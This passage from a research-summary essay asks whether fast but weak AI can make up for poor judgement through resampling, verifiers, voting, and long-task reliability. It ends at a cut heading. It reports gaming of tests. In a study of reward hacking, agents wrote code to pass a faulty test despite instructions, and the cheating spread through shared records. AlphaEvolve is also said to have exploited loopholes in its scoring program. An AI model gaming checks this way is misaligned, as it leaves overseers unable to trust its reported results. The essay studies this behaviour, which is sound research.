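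Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that software tests also let wrong answers through, although they look like a much better verifier. The team had models of varying ability write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then ran a far more thorough set on the accepted programs. One faulty program, meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

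The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than first attempts by GPT-4o, a stronger model. These models cannot catch up with GPT-4o by making more attempts, because extra attempts only help them find a program that is accepted, and too many of their accepted programs are wrong.

More attempts could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each working program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. Programs for the easy tasks passed within a few attempts. The remaining tasks were harder, so a program that eventually passed was more likely to be wrong. With a large enough penalty, it is best to make no attempts at all.

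These numbers come from small programming exercises and depend on the penalty assigned to a fault. For some models, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. But any verifier that passes some wrong answers imposes a limit of this kind. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers, which accept no wrong proofs, so a machine with one can keep trying indefinitely.

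### Can a model judge its own attempts?

Without a proof checker or a good set of tests, a model might pick out its own best attempts. In *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, two well-known methods, a model criticises and revises its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested these methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is a rough measure of size) and found that making more attempts worked better for the same amount of generated text.

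In the study, a model acting as verifier sometimes chose a different answer from the majority vote. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the verifier's in 4 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Larger models disagreed with the vote less often, on 30, 17 and 8 of 150 school maths problems as size increased, but were still usually wrong when they did. The counts for the largest model are too small to predict the results for models much bigger than these.

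Combining many mediocre verifiers can work much better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. The first answer was correct 68.4 percent of the time, and the majority answer was correct 72.2 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave only 69.1 percent, because a plain average gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one.

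Their method, Weaver, instead estimates how reliable each verifier is and weights it accordingly. It does this mostly from how often the verifiers agree, using a few marked answers to estimate how common right answers are. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, two that keep agreeing are probably both reliable. Weaver reached 87.7 percent, just above the 86.7 percent that o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time, scored with one attempt. Perfect selection from the same attempts would have given 91.9 percent.

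However, the verifiers' mistakes are not really independent. Adding more verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because they shared biases on hard questions. But good judgement need not take much computing once someone has assembled it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of only 400 million parameters to imitate the verifiers' combined verdict. It kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97 percent.

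Sunkaraneni and colleagues give a mathematical reason why even weak judgement can be enough. If a judge comparing a right answer with a wrong one prefers the right one 59 percent of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes would favour the right answer about 97 percent of the time. A fast machine can cast 101 votes quickly, so speed can strengthen judgement that is only slightly better than chance.

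Repeated sampling cannot create judgement where there is none. Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe a task in which every option but one is correct and nothing visible distinguishes the bad one. A machine choosing at random will produce many correct answers, but more sampling will not help it avoid the bad option. Real votes are also not fully independent. In their experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, three votes on each pair of answers gave almost all of the benefit.

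The judge did better with more information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues let it look through the rest of the software project while judging a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its average accuracy on pairs rose from 54 to 59 percent, and the share of the possible gain from choosing well that it captured rose from 24 to 40 percent.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) separates a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to recognise solutions. Two models with 9 billion parameters and the much stronger GLM-5.2 each made 32 attempts at a set of computer tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Each model then chose from the same 32 attempts by one of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

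The table shows how much of the possible gain each way of choosing captured. The possible gain is the difference in results between making one attempt and choosing perfectly among all the attempts.

| Attempts by | Chosen by | Attempts per task | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 33 weighted verifiers | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
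| GPT-5.4 nano (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | AI judges comparing pairs | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Suvarna and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 32 | 42.0% | 64.6% | 85.0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Suvarna and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 42.0% | 54.2% | 85.0% | 28% |

The bottom row, where a weak model makes many attempts and uses its own judgement to choose between them, is the closest to the fast moron. It captures only a little over a quarter of the gain, perhaps partly because of how the attempts were judged. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score attempts one at a time. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' maths experiments, scores of that kind tied more often as the number of attempts grew, while comparing pairs kept working. Suvarna and colleagues' judges also read a record of each attempt without running tests of their own.

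A fast machine also has to choose which problems are worth attempting. Before starting, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 percent chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

### Problems that take several steps

Guessing is very unlikely to succeed when an answer requires a long series of right choices. Suppose each step offers ten options, of which one is right, and the machine can test only the finished series. There are 10⁶ possible series of six steps, so a million tries can cover them all. A thousandfold speed-up allows a billion tries in the same time, which is enough for nine steps, only three more.

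Suppose that better judgement lets the machine cut the ten options to three at each step without ever discarding the right one. A million tries then cover twelve steps, because 3¹² is 531,441. Without that judgement, twelve steps would take 10¹² tries, so in this example the judgement helps as much as a millionfold speed-up. Better judgement also makes speed more useful, since a thousandfold speed-up now adds six steps instead of three.

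The machine needs far fewer tries if it can test each step as it goes, like a thief who hears a click when each dial of a safe is in the right place. Ten tries per step are then enough, so even a machine with no judgement gets through all twelve steps within 120 tries. For this reason, some researchers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Whether speed can make up for poor judgement therefore depends largely on whether a system can notice a wrong step before it builds on it.

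### The rate of exchange

Suppose a strong model has a 50% chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. With a perfect verifier, a weak model that succeeds one time in ten needs seven attempts to do as well. It needs 69 attempts if it succeeds one time in a hundred and 693 if it succeeds one time in a thousand, and no number is enough if it never succeeds.

Board games provide one of the cleaner measurements of how far extra search can make up for less training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. During a game, each network guided a search through possible moves. On the largest board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, about 225 times as much search could make up for a hundredfold cut in training.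 This trade-off is fairly favorable to speed, though Jones tested searches of at most 512 positions.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. The toy game is pure generate-and-test, because winning takes only more draws and a perfect way of comparing them. Jones says the matching win rates may be a coincidence. Hex is also unusually favourable to search, because its rules are fixed and always settle who has won. Even in Hex, networks played no better than at random below a minimum amount of training, which rose fourfold with each increase in board size.

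For language models, how far extra attempts can make up for poor judgement depends heavily on how hard the question is. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra thinking with one about 14 times larger that answered straight away. The study sorted competition maths questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model got them right, and gave both models the same total computing, counting training as well as use.

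Training a larger model takes a lot of computing, so this left the small one with a lot to spend on each question. Snell and colleagues' formula gives it M + 3(M − 1)/R times its usual computing per question, where M is how many times larger the other model is and R is the number of words written in use divided by the number read in training. If R is about one sixth, the small model gets about 260 times its usual computing. If R is 22, it gets only about 16 times.

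Extra thinking often let the small model beat the larger one on easy and medium questions, but it helped very little on the hardest, where the computing was better spent on training. Snell and colleagues concluded that computing for thinking and computing for training are not "1-to-1 exchangeable". The small model also turned about 38 percent of its right answers into wrong ones when it revised them one after another, so the team needed a vote or a verifier to recover the best answer from the series.

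Later results with better verifiers are more striking. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 competition maths problems when a process reward model guided its search. How well this worked depended strongly on the small model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Much of the judgement also came from the reward model rather than the small model.

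The best way to use extra thinking also varies. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared the main methods on eight models, generating over 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. No method was always best, but with the right one for each type of model, performance kept rising as the amount of computation grew.

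Suvarna and colleagues provide one of the most recent comparisons between many attempts by a small model and one attempt by a stronger model. With perfect selection, 32 attempts by Tmax-9B, the other small model in their study, succeeded on 84.0 percent of tasks in the easier of two sets, compared with 72.8 percent for one attempt by GLM-5.2. On the harder set, the two models performed about equally, at 61.8 percent for Tmax-9B and 62.3 percent for GLM-5.2. The advantage disappears without perfect selection. On the easier set, even GLM-5.2 reached only 64.6 percent when it chose from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, which is lower than its score when it solved the tasks itself.

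Many attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one attempt by a stronger model, but paying for a judge to choose among them may cancel the saving. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, five attempts per task by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62 percent of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per task by GPT-4o solved 24.00 percent for $39. The benchmark's own tests selected the correct solutions at no charge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had to pay AI judges to choose. With eight attempts per task, GPT-5.4 nano solved 76.16 percent of their software tasks at $1.10 per task, including the judging. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, was reported to solve 76.4 percent at $1.05 per task. The two systems ran under different conditions, but the extra attempts and judging seem to have used up the small model's price advantage.

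*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much existing models could gain from better judgement. It covers 21 models on 16 benchmarks and assumes a perfect judge who always picks the right model and the right attempt. At the same cost as each benchmark's best model, such a judge would remove 82 percent of the errors. It could also match the best model's accuracy for 85 percent less money. No such judge exists for most tasks, so these figures are upper limits, but they suggest that the models already produce many right answers that nobody picks out.

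Problems that no person has solved are at the far end of the scale. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt and formal verification of every solution. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, so each solution cost roughly $10,000 on average. Someone who wanted a particular problem solved might spend far more without success. All the solutions came from the newest model tested, although the older models had the same budget.

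Speed can therefore replace quality when a weak system is sometimes right and a quick verifier rejects nearly all of its mistakes. With a perfect verifier, the average number of attempts needed is roughly one divided by the system's success rate. That means tens of attempts if it succeeds a few percent of the time, and about a thousand if it succeeds once in a thousand. The fast moron argument goes too far if it assumes that the same machine must both produce the ideas and judge them. It rules out AI research driven by a fast machine with poor judgement only if that research lacks verifiers of this kind.

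## Do errors build up or get corrected over a long task?

A machine that repeatedly tries the same short problem needs to succeed only once. In a long task where each step uses the result of the last, one unnoticed mistake can ruin everything that follows. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never corrects itself, has a 90 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error. The chance falls to 37 percent for a hundred steps and to about one in 23,000 for a thousand. Running the system faster does not change these odds, but it leaves time to check the work and redo parts of it.

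### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks that take a person between about a second and 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each AI system attempt every task about eight times, and fitted a curve showing how each system's success rate fell as tasks got longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

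Task lengths are measured by how long people take, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The same agent run a hundred times faster would finish sooner, but its horizon would stay about the same unless it had been running out of time.

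Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

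The latest figures are also the least certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the system could already do most of the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

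The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

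A tenfold increase in how long a task takes people may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

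### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent that can do an hour's work may fail at eight hours' work because it has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again counted in human time. The chance of failing at a given moment, for an agent that has lasted until then, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of h completes a task of length T with probability 2^(−T/h), the same formula that gives the survival of a radioactive atom with a half-life of h. Doubling the length of the task therefore squares the probability of success.

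The model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon will be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in METR's first results, METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough to the prediction, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

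Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and works at human speed. It then completes an eight-hour task with probability 2⁻⁸, or once in 256 tries. Running it a hundred times faster doesn't change the odds, but each full try takes about five minutes, so one success takes about twenty hours on average instead of 85 days. This is a large gain, but only for someone who can tell the one good result from the 255 bad ones.

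In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. The analysis adds a parameter k, so the probability of success is 2^(−(T/h)^k). The rate is constant when k is 1, and a lower k means that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

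This makes a large difference to the example. The table shows the chance of completing an eight-hour task with a one-hour horizon under each curve, and the average time to one success at a hundred times human speed. The figures for METR's curve are based on an assumed 80 percent horizon one fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon.

| Curve | Chance of success | Average number of tries | Average time per success |
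|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 0.4% | 256 | 20 hours |
| Falling rate, as estimated for AI (k = 0.6) | 9% | 11 | 54 minutes |
| METR's curve | 14% | 7 | 34 minutes |
| Falling rate, as estimated for people (k = 0.37) | 22% | 4.5 | 21 minutes |

So the half-life model probably greatly underestimated agents' success on tasks well beyond their horizons. It also overestimated their ability to complete short tasks with very high reliability. Ord calls 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain because the falling-rate curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the falling-rate curve makes those horizons a twentieth as long.

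*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves cannot show that agents get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Ord had noted this in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and ten minutes on the rest. It will succeed on about 47 percent of one-hour tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. Few failures come after the first hour because the agent has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks, even though the hazard rate on each task is constant.

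The same mixture undermines the calculation of 256 tries, which assumes that every try at a task has the same independent chance of success. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Where an agent always fails, more tries don't help, even at a hundred times the speed. According to Zhao, a system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases across METR's data, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent.

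### Small gains in accuracy, and mistakes that breed mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that modest gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects a mistake, the longest task an agent can complete half the time has ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer. Extra speed doesn't increase the number of steps unless the system uses it to raise p.

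Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant by giving models a long but simple task. Each model received a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn it got one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

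Part of the trouble was the growing amount of text the models had to read, but their own mistakes also contributed. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, then tested the models on turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the models got that turn wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Larger models coped better with long records but still made more mistakes after seeing their own. Running a model with this tendency faster just brings it to the error-prone turns sooner.

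Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents. They estimate that something similar happened in 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test. For example, an agent might repeat an earlier mistake until it could no longer succeed. These estimates are rough judgements about published examples, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Zhao shows that a model can also become less accurate at the same steps when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Estimating accuracy per step from short tasks and assuming it stays constant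 can therefore overstate how well a model will do on long ones.

However, self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. A faster machine can do this extra thinking in the same time, so speed improves the answer here.

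Agents working on METR's tasks also became better at changing their approach when an action failed. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. More of o1's failures than GPT-4's came from giving up too early, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder.

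### Using speed to correct mistakes

The reply to the fast moron argument is that a fast machine can check its work along the way and redo the parts that went wrong. Take again the agent with a half-life of one hour, working at a hundred times human speed with a constant hazard rate. Suppose that after each hour's worth of work it can detect any mistake and return to the last good version. Each hour's worth then takes two tries on average, so an eight-hour task takes 16 hours' worth of work, which the machine does in under ten minutes. Without the checks it needed twenty hours. This works only if the agent can detect its mistakes and the checks are quick.

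It also works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, which a fast machine could easily handle. But the paper also describes a 22-minute run in which an agent took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the system. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and going back to an earlier version does not unsend the message.

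Where no test can detect a mistake, the machine can do each step several times and take a vote. For a choice between two answers, each vote being right with probability p, the majority of five independent votes is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If five independent votes are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 99 percent of the time. A system with 90 percent accuracy per step completes a hundred steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. With five votes per step, it succeeds 42 percent of the time. Voting takes five times as much work, which is a small increase for a machine running a hundred times faster.

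If p is 40 percent, however, five votes lower accuracy to 32 percent, and 101 votes lower it to about 2 percent. With two possible answers, adding votes moves the majority toward certainty of being right if p is above 50 percent, and toward certainty of being wrong if p is below it. This is the clearest case in which speed could turn poor judgement into more confident error. With many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one, so it can still win when p is 40 percent if the wrong answers are all different.

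Other uses of the same computing can also work better than voting. Sinha and colleagues had a model answer each turn of their task many times and took the majority answer, which helped only slightly. Letting the model reason step by step for the same number of words worked much better.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well voting can work under good conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

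The team gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed all the moves without a mistake.

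The mathematics resembles that of a gambler who bets until one side is ahead by a fixed amount. If an answer is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative, and the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With an error rate of one in a thousand, about what the team saw in shorter answers, requiring a lead of three reduces the rate to about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 0.1 percent. Without voting, the model would make around a thousand mistakes. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong could probably finish if the system required a lead of eight. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

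The voting works because the task is split so finely. If each call had to produce many moves, two correct-looking answers would seldom match exactly, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Small steps also prevent self-conditioning, since no call includes a long record of earlier work. *LEAD* (2026) splits the Towers of Hanoi and a jumping-checkers puzzle in the same way, so that mistakes do not accumulate through what the model reads. The drawback is that a call given only the present position cannot detect that an earlier call made a poor choice.

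This experiment is the best evidence that a fast machine of limited ability can do long, exact work. But the machine did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left for later. They add that models often suggest the same strategy when nobody provides one. This is some evidence of insight, though the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle and many textbooks contain its solution.

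Other tasks would allow this only if somebody knows the steps in advance, a short description can contain everything that matters about the work so far, and the model is more likely to give the right answer to a step than any particular wrong one. Processing a large number of similar forms would probably qualify, and so would many long calculations, although an ordinary computer program may do those more cheaply. In an early extension, Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote on how to divide up a problem as well as on the answers to its parts. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

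METR's long tasks are a harder case, because METR chose tasks that are hard to divide. It counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. Research is often like this. A surprising result may mean that an experiment went wrong, that the theory behind it is wrong, or that the researcher should have been studying something else. The next step depends on which explanation is right, and a vote helps only if the voters tend to judge that correctly.

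### When copies make the same mistake

Every calculation above that shows a benefit from voting assumes that the votes are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt. Randomness in choosing words makes their answers differ somewhat, but a question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. Asking the same model a hundred times is therefore closer to asking one person to reconsider than to asking a hundred people.

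Suppose the system in the earlier example is still right 90 percent of the time but makes two kinds of mistakes. On 8 percent of steps every copy is wrong, and on the other 92 percent each copy is right about 98 percent of the time. Five votes then raise accuracy to only 92 percent, and more votes cannot raise it further. The chance of completing a hundred steps is about one in 4,000, compared with 42 percent if all the mistakes were independent.

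Meyerson and colleagues ran into this problem even in a puzzle whose steps are all very similar. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never made a mistake on the same move. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The team suggests rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Different models should help most where their training differs, though models trained on much the same text will share some mistakes.

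Agents that work together can also pass on mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

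When working alone, 7 percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

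Cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Besides signalling what was acceptable, the record gave agents working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

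Some results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

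They do show that a group of agents can be less reliable than its members are alone. A hundred agents who read each other's work before voting may in effect cast only a few independent votes. Running them faster gives a bad idea more rounds to spread each day. Keeping them apart until they have voted would avoid this, but they would also miss each other's warnings and good ideas.

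## Where has fast AI output turned into results, and where has it not?

In practical work, fast AI output has been most useful where people or programs can reject wrong answers quickly and with little effort. This is often possible in mathematics and in tuning computer systems. Security reports and ordinary software are harder to check because part of the checking still takes an expert's time.

| Output | What checks it | Cost of a check | What can still go wrong |
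|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical object or faster algorithm | A program that computes a score | From seconds to about 100 hours of computing | The scoring program may have a loophole |
| A formal proof | A proof checker | Computer time, once the proof is in formal language | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| A report of a security flaw | The software's maintainers | Expert time for every report | A harmless bug may look like a vulnerability |
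| A change to a software product | Tests, reviewers and later use | Some human attention, unless reviewers skip it | Defects may go unnoticed for months |

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is generate-and-test on a large scale. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a program that gives each solution a score.
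2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. The new program goes into the database, which supplies the next round. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon.

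One of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is fast and generates most of the suggestions. The slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally provides better ones.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable problem: connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. An evaluator can count the links and lower the score for forbidden loops. AlphaEvolve's model usually writes a search program instead of editing the network directly, and the program then has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best network so far. One slow call to the model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

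AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

AlphaEvolve has also been useful inside Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. A faster matrix routine cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1 percent, which is a real but very small case of AI improving AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

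Georgiev and colleagues came close to testing speed against quality directly. They varied the number of parallel searches on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Twenty searches beat the published record much sooner than two did, but used more model calls in total. They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per word read and a thirtieth as much per word written. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the record for a few dollars.

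The cheap model did worse on a harder problem, constructing Nikodym sets, and never found the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. But some runs did better with occasional suggestions from a weaker model than with the best model alone, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

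Much of the judgement in these results came from people. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator. For example, if a quantity must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, a program can score well even if the quantity is negative between them. A faster search will find such loopholes sooner, and someone has to notice and close them. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

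Advice from experts also made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a grid of q × q points. It first found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large. It soon found sets that left out roughly that many, though the hint didn't explain how to build them. The model could evidently already write the better programs, but it had not searched in the right direction or for long enough.

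Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. It also cannot work on problems that need experiments done by hand, because the program that scores its answers has to run automatically. AlphaEvolve therefore supports the reply to the fast moron argument only where a person has already built good judgement into the scoring program.

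### Mathematical results of 2026

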